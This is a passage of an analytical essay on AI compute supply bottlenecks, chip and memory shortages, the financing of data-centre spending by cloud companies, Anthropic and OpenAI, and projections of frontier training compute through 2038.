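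Packaging, which TSMC mainly does with a process called CoWoS, is easier to expand. It was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Supply eased as TSMC added capacity but has since tightened again, and by July 2026 lead times ran into 2027, according to AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026). Doubling capacity in about two years means growth of 41% a year. Some of the overflow is going to other packaging companies, according to *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026).

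Memory makers can again shift capacity away from consumer products, but the trade-off is worse. A gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so each extra gigabyte of HBM for AI removes three or four from phones and PCs. Patel expects smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026, with most of the loss among cheaper phones. Epoch AI reports that some customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and even for the EUV scanners.

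Estimates of how long it takes to build a data centre vary more. Epoch AI gives one to three years for sites above a gigawatt, and the Abilene site was due to reach 1.2 GW two years after work began. Patel says that most data centres take less than a year and that Amazon has built some in eight months. Large sites open one building at a time, so the first chips can start running long before the last. Epoch AI's records show that SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, went from no computing capacity in February 2025 to 280,000 H100-equivalents by October, with about 1.1 million planned for July 2026.

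Labour could become a constraint. About 5,000 people worked on the Abilene site, and at that rate 100 GW would take more than 400,000 workers. The US has about 800,000 electricians. Patel expects builders to reduce the labour needed on site by having factories in Asia assemble whole rows of servers with their cooling and power equipment.

Buyers have more alternatives for power than for any other step. Only three companies make the most efficient large gas turbines, but Patel counts 16 suppliers of gas generating equipment, including converted aircraft and ship engines. These alternatives cost more, but he estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the full cost of running an H100 only from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. Batteries could also free up perhaps a fifth of the American grid's capacity, which utilities keep for a few peak hours a year, though Patel says regulations make this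 difficult.

### Which step is tightest

In September 2026, TSMC was still short of 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and packaging, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026). Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027. A Broadcom director quoted in Jacobs's *Broadcom sounds the alarm* said he would once have called TSMC's capacity effectively infinite, and that lasers and circuit boards were now scarce too. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported much the same shortages in December.

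Most of these sources place the bottleneck in chip manufacturing, but they disagree about which part of it. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because every AI chip needs a die, memory and packaging, and extra supply of one is wasted until the others catch up. Prices don't show which is scarcest, because memory makers raise their prices when supply is short, while TSMC mostly rations its supply.

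Power can delay a particular site, but the case that it limits the whole industry in 2026 is weak. Data centres use only 3% to 4% of American power, by Patel's figures, so they can grow much faster than the grid for some years by taking a larger share. He expects that share to reach 10% by 2028. Aschenbrenner expected power to be the tightest limit, and a Stanford course page makes the same claim, treating the slowest-growing input as the limit on all computing. It lists growth of 15% a year for energy capacity and 45% for chip production, but comparing those rates is misleading while AI uses a small share of electricity.

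### Output and prices since 2023

The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth appears to be slowing further, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

Slower growth could mean that supply ran short or that demand weakened, though growth in 2023 also started from a much smaller base. Prices help distinguish a shortage from weaker demand, since weaker demand would push prices down.

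Until the end of 2025, more money bought more computing rather than just higher prices. Performance per dollar rose 40% to 49% a year, so increasing computing 2.5× a year required spending to grow only about 1.7× to 1.8× a year. Memory followed the same pattern. The four big designers' spending on it grew 2.7×, from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips grew 4.0× to 4.5× a year. Some of that gain came from faster memory rather than more of it. Prices might have fallen further if supply had been more elastic.

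One of Nesov's commenters estimated that chip production and computing per square millimetre together would grow only 1.56× a year. The remaining factor of 1.6 came largely from better chip designs and from moving wafer capacity to AI, and the capacity left to move is running out.

DRAM prices rose sharply in 2026. Patel estimated in March that DRAM for phones had gone from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12 in a year, and he expected the price to double again. The rise continued into the third quarter, when SK Hynix raised its average DRAM price by almost 30%.

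Rental prices for the H100 are especially informative because the chip hasn't changed. In 2024 it rented for about $2 an hour. Patel reasons that with an unlimited supply of newer chips, competition would have pushed that down to about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Instead he saw AI companies sign two- and three-year contracts at up to $2.40. These were probably among the highest prices, and his firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data to investors in this market. Better software also accounts for part of the increase, since an H100 can now produce more text, from a better model, than it could in 2023.

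The evidence for newer chips is weaker. The newsletter FutureParty reported in April 2026 that rents for Blackwell chips had nearly doubled. AI Central reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. Patel puts the usual rent at $10 billion to $13 billion a year per gigawatt, which is $2.10 to $2.70 an hour for each GB200 chip. Google must either be paying a very high price for immediate access or be getting more than GPUs.

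Supply can still jump when a buyer has ordered early enough. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, and the total computing capacity shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Patel says Google raised its orders for TPU capacity several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely for chips it would sell to Anthropic. When Google later asked for more, TSMC offered only 5% to 10% extra for 2026. The timing suggests that chips ordered early enough arrive about a year later.

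### Is demand outrunning supply?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of a given size grows about 3.4× a year, while demand for them grows about 10×. To estimate supply, Epoch calculated how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and adjusted the result to match 111 real tests of a near-identical earlier version. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

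The number of output tokens the chips could produce depends heavily on how much input the model processes. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input, that falls to 6 billion, and with 128,000, as in long coding sessions, it falls to 500 million.

Epoch AI compares this with what software engineers might use. If every engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. At the growth rates above, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold a year. If demand starts at 4 billion, it would overtake supply in about a year and a half for short requests and in five months for medium ones, and it already exceeds supply for the longest. If demand starts at 200 million, it would take more than four years to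 overtake supply for short requests. The estimates are therefore much stronger evidence of a shortage for long coding tasks than of a general shortage.

Another weakness of the tenfold growth rate is that it comes from tokens that Google and other providers actually processed, so suppliers must have found a way to serve them. They did so partly by using smaller and more efficient models, which the 3.4× figure leaves out because it holds model size constant. The real conflict is over access to the largest models, whose prices Epoch AI expects to rise while everyday users move to smaller ones. Companies were already rationing in 2026, when Anthropic cut its users' quotas at busy times and Google told Meta it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted.

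The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, considers the shortage temporary. He points out that companies plan at least a trillion dollars of data centres, that efficiency is improving quickly, and that the shortage in the first half of 2026 came mostly from one use, software development. The planned spending is a weak argument against Epoch AI, whose projection already assumes rapid growth in capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the big cloud companies' capex was exactly on its earlier trend. Efficiency is a stronger argument, but cheaper tokens also lead people to use more of them.

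### Growing in steps

Epoch AI argues that longer lead times will slow growth even if investors have enough money. A thousandfold increase in a developer's compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows in advance what it would earn. Investors therefore prefer to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide whether to continue.

The more computing a developer wants, the longer it takes to get. A developer can rent less than $30 million of computing almost immediately, and can buy up to $1 billion of GPUs in about six months. An investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Spending grows tenfold four times between $30 million and $300 billion, so each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait on average.

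Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion of computing in mid-2025 and was expanding it 2.2× a year. At that pace, the company would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. The delays accumulate from one step to the next and push the date to about 2035. The argument concerns a developer's total computing, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of their chips.

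The size of the delay is uncertain, and Epoch AI's estimates of it are inconsistent. Its main calculation adds a year for every tenfold increase, but in its closing discussion the expected figure is eight months, and four is considered plausible.

Companies can avoid much of the delay by ordering before they know the results. Google has paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, according to Patel, and Samsung is negotiating supply contracts of three to five years. Builders can work on several buildings at once and apply for permits before the funding arrives. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Investors might also learn to use tests of a model to predict its revenue before it has sales.

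OpenAI signed large contracts early, and for about four months many suppliers refused to deal with it because they doubted it could pay. Anthropic bought less because it feared bankruptcy if its revenue fell short. When its revenue grew faster than expected, Anthropic had to find compute at short notice, from less reliable providers or by sharing revenue with cloud companies. Waiting for evidence was therefore expensive, which gives developers a reason to take larger steps than Epoch AI assumes.

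The argument applies better to their suppliers. Patel says that Nvidia plans for somewhat less computing than OpenAI and Anthropic want, and some companies further down the chain prepare for only half. Each waits for evidence of its own before it expands, so the delays add up. A buyer could shorten them by taking on the risk, as SK Hynix's customers have offered to do. Patel suggests that someone could pay ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten scanners two years later, but doubts that ASML would agree.

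The data do not yet clearly show the slowdown. The capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Under current plans it would grow more slowly, from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million at the start of 2028, doubling about every ten months. Another company could still announce a larger site, but construction takes two years, so work would need to have started already for the site to be finished by then.

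## Who pays for the spending, and how large it could become

Suppliers expand only as fast as buyers commit to pay them, and most of the money so far has come from four American companies. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta spent about $250 billion on capital expenditure in 2024. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, which would be an increase of about 71% a year.

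| Company | Capex planned for 2026 | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $210 billion | −$26.1 billion |

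The capex plans come from Fitzgerald and the cash flows from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. The plans totaled about $640 billion in January and grew during the year. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late.

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have given no figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Meta says it will keep investing aggressively. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion for the four is likely, Epoch AI gets a little over $1 trillion by extending the trend, and 王 reports an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion. SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, plans to increase its spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.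 No other company in this group has announced a threefold increase, and SpaceX raised only about $86 billion from its public share sale in June.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend and earn

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. If that tripled every year, it would reach $4 trillion in 2030, so the current growth rate cannot last much longer than a couple of years.

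Anthropic's revenue figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic published them in a filing with the US securities regulator before it listed its shares. OpenAI's figures come from press reports of a call with investors on 10 November, and OpenAI declined to comment on them.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic (confirmed) | OpenAI (reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
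| Growth from the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

The OpenAI revenue figure comes from an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, and the loss comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The two companies also count revenue differently. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that Anthropic records the full price when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, while OpenAI records only its own share of some sales made through cloud companies. It also reports that OpenAI told investors in September that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, which is compatible with a $10 billion quarter if sales rose quickly between July and September.

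Anthropic's adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and $2 billion of charitable charges. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but lost money in the third, mainly because it had to buy compute at short notice. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* puts the cost of this short-term compute at $5 billion, half of the quarter's total. The filing says it was significantly more expensive than compute under multi-year contracts.

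Anthropic has commitments of $895.4 billion that run until 2045, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Under one contract, it pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, although either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that Anthropic needs revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year to honour its commitments. In the third quarter, its revenue was running at $68 billion a year.

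### When capex overtook cash flow

The cheapest money for a large company is the cash its existing business produces. This is called operating cash flow, and what remains after capex is free cash flow. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted trends for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, and found operating cash flow growing about 23% a year and capex about 70%. On those trends, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and free cash flow would fall to zero.

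The projection was right, or slightly late. The four companies in the table had a combined shortfall of $26 billion that quarter, even without Oracle, whose capex had already passed its cash flow on Epoch AI's trends. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossing to the second quarter. Alphabet and Meta had shortfalls sooner than their own trends implied (early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta).

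Some of the shortfall was temporary. Alphabet paid a European fine of $5.2 billion and built up a stock of TPUs to sell, and Amazon collects much of its cash in the last three months of the year. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

If both trends continued, operating cash flow would cover about 72% of capex one year after the crossing and 52% after two. Forecasts compiled by Reuters also show capex growing faster than cash flow, with the five companies' yearly capex rising by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and their cash flow by about $340 billion (The Next Web, 2026). The rating agency S&P expects six large builders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and does not expect a recovery until 2029, according to 王.

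The companies have started to raise money from outside. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. Meta still has more than $82 billion in cash and tradable securities, but it plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) points out that selling shares would dilute existing owners and that borrowing would add expense and risk.

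FactSet (2026) lists leasing beside debt and share sales as a growing source of money. Meta owns 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. Outside investors supply the other $33 billion or so, and Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases and has another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that have not yet begun. Published capex therefore leaves out a large part of what these companies have agreed to pay.

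### How Anthropic leased $34.5 billion of chips

Anthropic can't borrow as cheaply as Alphabet, because it has had substantial revenue for only a few years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic still obtained more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs.

AI XPV Platform, a separate company that exists only for this deal, borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo, buys the racks of chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the racks delivered. They expect to have lent about $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

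The debt has three layers, or tranches. Lenders in the first two have first claim on payments and on the proceeds of any sale. Broadcom, which helps Google make the TPUs, also guarantees both.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

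If Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $10 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders, who are owed $30 billion, would get $10 billion from the sale and $20 billion from Broadcom. The B lenders, who are owed $4.5 billion, would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion. Broadcom's liability is reportedly capped at $29 billion, so the A1 and A2 lenders would lose principal only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion. Broadcom could also take over the lease.

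The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, which would come to $660 million a year on the $24 billion A2 tranche. Broadcom's guarantee saves Anthropic less than that on the tranche, because the A2 lenders are repaid first and would accept a lower rate than the B lenders even without it.

If Treasury bonds yield about 4%, the average interest rate across the three tranches is 6%. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at that rate takes about $8.2 billion a year, or about 12% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Before the deal closed, *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, reported that the parties meant to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet.

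The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data centres. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and pass them on to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt for one site, Lake Mariner, still pays 7.75% interest, so lenders see some risk there, perhaps of construction delays.

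The two sets of loans total nearly $50 billion, for a programme Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The evidence supports that conclusion for 2026 and 2027, but lenders' reliance on guarantees makes it hard to apply to later years. Investors lent only 13% of the chip money without a guarantee. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW by 2028. At the first deal's cost per GW, that would take up to $690 billion of debt and up to $580 billion of guarantees from Broadcom. Lenders might well stop treating a guarantee of that size as safe.

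Smaller cloud companies also rely on other companies' credit. In a sponsored article in The Information, executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda explain how customers' contracts help them borrow. Nebius could use Meta's credit because Meta agreed to buy any GPUs that Nebius failed to sell. The article calls capital the main bottleneck, but the executives sound less worried. The CoreWeave executive expects lenders will always finance contracts with creditworthy customers. The Lambda executive thinks timing can be the bigger problem, because demand grows faster than anyone can build data centres. All three companies want to attract capital, so they have a reason to sound confident.

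### The case that the money won't come back

Sceptics compare the revenue from AI with the revenue that would justify the spending. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia calculated that the industry needed $600 billion a year in revenue. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach compared that with actual revenue of $50 billion to $100 billion in early 2026 and estimated that direct AI revenue covered roughly 15% of AI capex.

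A version of this test with current figures can start from Epoch AI's $38 billion gigawatt site, which costs $8.5 billion a year including a return on the capital, or about 22 cents for each dollar of capex. Lee and Greenbaum's estimate of $765 billion of AI spending in 2026 therefore creates costs of about $171 billion a year. If AI companies spend 59% of their revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, their customers have to pay

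> $171 billion ÷ 0.59 ≈ $290 billion a year

to cover the capacity bought in 2026 alone. Adding Bank of America's projection of $1.16 trillion for 2027 raises that to about $730 billion. The whole market for generative AI is approaching $200 billion a year, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, who cite the research group Exponential View. The test is somewhat too strict, because Meta and Google use part of their new capacity to sell advertising, and some of the rest runs ordinary cloud services.

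The chips may also lose their value before they earn back their cost. About 65% of Alphabet's investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking, which the company expects to use for six years. If the same share applies to $200 billion of capex in 2026, the equipment will add about $22 billion a year to Alphabet's costs. A three-year life would raise that to about $43 billion. Dubach notes that the cost of running a model of given ability has been falling by a factor of 50 to 200 a year, so new chips could make old ones uncompetitive long before year six.

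Some of the demand also depends on the suppliers' own money. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $25 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a further credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute to Anthropic. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports that Anthropic also raised $26 billion in a private sale when it listed its shares in November. The buyers included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, all of which sell Anthropic chips or computing.

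This arrangement concentrates the risk. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, Broadcom would lose orders, its Anthropic shares would lose value, and it would have to pay out on its guarantee, all at once. Dubach compares the whole build-out to a leveraged buyout, in which the buyer borrows to acquire a business and relies on its earnings to repay the debt. Such a deal fails if the earnings are too small or arrive too late, or if borrowing becomes more expensive.

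Price competition makes the first of those more likely. Anthropic's filing shows that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively.

### What the optimists answer

Revenue has been growing fast enough to close the gap within a few years. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. That is about as fast as any company of their size has ever grown, or faster, according to You and Bye. Few technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue double it in a year.

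Growth has slowed since the spring, when Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in one quarter, but growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 over a year. A $200 billion market that tripled each year would pass the $730 billion in the sceptics' test in about 14 months. It would take nearly two years if it doubled each year, and more than three if it grew by 50% a year. Companies could cover a shortfall of a year or two with cash and loans, but one of three years or more would be much harder to finance while they were also paying for new capacity.

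You and Bye do not claim to know which of these will happen. The jump in 2026 came largely from coding agents, and revenue could level off once most software developers have them, just as growth slowed to threefold in the year after ChatGPT's first success. Revenue could jump again if AI learns to do other kinds of office work. You and Bye argue that it would keep rising for some time even if the models stopped improving, because many potential customers have not started using them.

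Supplier investment helps Anthropic buy compute before it has earned the money, but sales have to fund most of its long-run compute spending. Even if Amazon invests its full $33 billion, that covers only a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Anthropic's $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers, including about 250 that had each paid at least $10 million over the previous year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

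The evidence on depreciation also supports the optimists so far. Much of the fall in running costs comes from better software and smaller models, which also make old chips more productive. That is consistent with the rise in H100 rents during 2026. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins says that even Nvidia's V100 and A100, which date from 2017 and 2020, still earn strong returns, though his company's business is renting out such chips. But all of this happened during a shortage, and if supply caught up with demand, the oldest chips would probably lose their customers first.

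For now, customers are taking up the cloud companies' new capacity. In the third quarter, cloud revenue grew 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google, and Google's cloud business made an operating profit of 36% of sales. Microsoft has also signed contracts for $677 billion of future business. These profits somewhat overstate the return on the investment, because much of the equipment the companies have bought has barely begun to depreciate.

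Investors seem to want a faster payback from the companies that build data centres, but they have not stopped funding AI. Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever after its third-quarter results, falling more than 12%, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). The four companies together lost almost $900 billion of market value. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports. It sold the shares above its initial price range, and they rose about 18% on the first day.

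### How the spending compares with past booms

Worldwide AI spending of $765 billion in 2026 is about 2.3% of American GDP and 0.7% of world GDP, based on the ratios in clawdbytes's (2026) summary of Epoch AI's work. Forecasts of the four cloud companies' spending in 2027 range from $1 trillion to $1.3 trillion, or 3% to 4% of American GDP.

Comparisons with earlier projects often confuse one year's spending with the total over many years. The table shows the two separately and gives each total as a share of a single year's GDP.

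| Programme | Peak year, share of GDP | Whole programme, share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | about 0.9% |
| Apollo | 0.4% | about 3% |
| American telecoms, 1996–2001 | about 1% | about 5% |
| British railways, 1840s | about 7% | about 40% |
| AI | 2.3% (2026) | about 23% (2026–2031) |

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and Apollo about $25 billion, in the dollars of the time. American telecoms companies invested roughly $500 billion between 1996 and 2001, much of it borrowed, and many went bankrupt when traffic grew more slowly than they expected. The last AI figure comes from Lee and Greenbaum's scenario, in which spending totals $7.6 trillion over six years.

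Annual AI spending is already a larger share of the economy than Apollo, the Manhattan Project or the telecoms boom was at its peak, but only about a third of the share that railways reached in 1847. If the four companies' capex kept growing 70% a year, it would pass that share in 2029.

The railway comparison is less reassuring than it looks because Britain's railways lasted for decades, while AI servers last perhaps six years. AI companies therefore have to repeat much of their spending just to keep the capacity they have. But the comparison also makes the AI spending look larger than it should, because it divides worldwide spending by one country's GDP. Even the $7.6 trillion is only about 7% of one year's world GDP.

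### How high could budgets go?

If the four companies' capex grew 70% a year, it would reach $6.1 trillion in 2030, or about 18% of today's US GDP. Developers would need even more to keep their compute growing fourfold a year. Once they use most of the world's AI chips, industry capex would have to more than double every year, starting from $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would take dramatic changes in the economy.

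Unless governments pay, AI revenue caps spending at a lower level. Over the long run, AI companies' payments for compute have to cover at least the builders' yearly capex. If compute takes 59% of AI revenue, capex of $1 trillion a year requires more than $1.7 trillion of revenue, about 1.5% of world GDP, before the builders earn any return. Revenue is $200 billion today, and would reach that level in about two years if it tripled each year, three if it doubled, and more than five if it grew 50% a year. The $1 trillion of capex planned for 2027 therefore depends on investors who expect growth near the top of that range or are willing to wait.

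Forecasters of AI progress have usually capped spending at a share of GDP. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), an influential attempt to predict when AI would transform the economy, assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Her 2025 figure was close, since the compute for Grok 4 that year would have cost $0.5 billion to $1 billion at the H100 rental prices that Denain and Wu assume. Her growth rate now looks too low, since spending would not reach the cap until the early 2040s.

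Cotra's 1% limit is also looser than it seems, because it applies to the cost of one run. A 100-day run costs 10% to 20% of the price of the chips it uses. A run costing 1% of American GDP, about $330 billion, would therefore need chips worth $1.65 trillion to $3.3 trillion, more than the whole industry is expected to spend in 2027.

In Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), spending depends on what AI can do. Investment speeds up once AI can perform enough of the economy's work for investors to take notice, and it stops growing faster than the economy when it reaches a set share of world output. Early success can therefore cause spending to reach that share many years sooner.

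GATE, an economic model published in 2025 by Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, does not assume such a fixed share. In the model, more compute and better algorithms automate more tasks, automation raises output, and investors decide how much to put into AI based on those future gains. Under the default settings, they immediately invest trillions of dollars a year, far more than anyone was spending in 2025. The world spends so much on wages that even a modest chance of automating much of that work sooner is very valuable. If automation would add $20 trillion a year to output, and an extra $1 trillion of investment had a one-in-ten chance of bringing it forward by a year, the expected gain would be $2 trillion.

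But a private investor would receive only part of that gain. If competition between AI companies passed three-quarters of it on to customers, the investor could expect only $500 billion back from a $1 trillion investment and would refuse. GATE also assumes that investors can foresee how much compute automation will take, whereas real investors have to learn this gradually from sales. And it assumes that AI can automate almost the entire economy, so anyone who doubts that today's methods can do this will put the justified investment far lower. GATE is therefore better evidence that very large budgets could be worthwhile for society than that companies will be able to raise them.

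## How much training compute different budgets and chip costs would buy

Nesov's $140 billion training system for 2028 is a convenient starting point for working out what a given budget could buy in the 2030s. It performs 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s at peak in 16-bit arithmetic. *Slowdown After 2028* assumes that a run lasts three and a half months, or about 9.2 million seconds, and achieves 40% of that speed:

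> 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s × 9.2 × 10⁶ s × 0.4 ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Nesov rounds this to 5 × 10²⁸.

### Checking the reference against Abilene

Nesov based his projection partly on OpenAI's site in Abilene, which is now running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that by November 2026 it had about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, 824 MW of power for computing equipment and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100-equivalent, its peak speed is about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Nesov had expected 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for $22 billion to $28 billion. He was nearly right about the speed, but the cost per FLOP/s was about 35% above the midpoint of his range.

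If performance per dollar improves 1.4× a year from Abilene's level, $140 billion will buy about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in late 2028. The same run would then deliver 3.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a third less than the reference. Part of the gap arises because Nesov extrapolated speed from its growth since 2022 but cost from its growth only since 2024. At his own chip prices, $140 billion would buy about 15% less speed than he assumes.

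The cost estimate for a second site is only weak evidence for Abilene's cost. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put that site at $35.8 billion for 946 MW in August 2026. Both sites work out at almost exactly $38 billion per gigawatt, the same as in Epoch AI's model of a typical data centre, so the estimates probably rest on a standard rate rather than the owners' accounts.

The reference system, equal to about 15 million H100s, is also much larger than any single site due by 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects that the site in Shackelford County, Texas, will reach 4.2 million H100 equivalents by the end of that year. A developer would have to link three or four sites of that size. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that connections between data centres, if they kept growing on trend, could support training runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the links should not prevent this.

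### Ten years after the reference

The estimates for 2038 multiply the reference by three factors:

> compute in 2038 = 5 × 10²⁸ × budget multiple × (yearly growth in performance per dollar)¹⁰ × one-time saving

The growth rates run from 1.2× to 1.5× a year, the plausible range for hardware. They already include the gains from narrower number formats, so a move to those formats would not raise the results further. The one-time saving assumes that suppliers accept lower margins, which doubles the compute each dollar buys. That is generous, since removing Nvidia's whole margin would increase compute per dollar by only 1.6× to 1.9×.

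Each cell shows the compute of the largest run in FLOP, followed by its average yearly growth since 2028.

| Price of the system in 2038 | Saving from margins | Hardware at 1.2× a year | Hardware at 1.4× a year | Hardware at 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $140 billion (flat) | none | 3.1 × 10²⁹ (1.20×) | 1.4 × 10³⁰ (1.40×) | 2.9 × 10³⁰ (1.50×) |
| $140 billion (flat) | 2× | 6.2 × 10²⁹ (1.29×) | 2.9 × 10³⁰ (1.50×) | 5.8 × 10³⁰ (1.61×) |
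| $420 billion (3×) | none | 9.3 × 10²⁹ (1.34×) | 4.3 × 10³⁰ (1.56×) | 8.7 × 10³⁰ (1.67×) |
| $420 billion (3×) | 2× | 1.9 × 10³⁰ (1.44×) | 8.7 × 10³⁰ (1.67×) | 1.7 × 10³¹ (1.79×) |
| $1.4 trillion (10×) | none | 3.1 × 10³⁰ (1.51×) | 1.4 × 10³¹ (1.76×) | 2.9 × 10³¹ (1.89×) |
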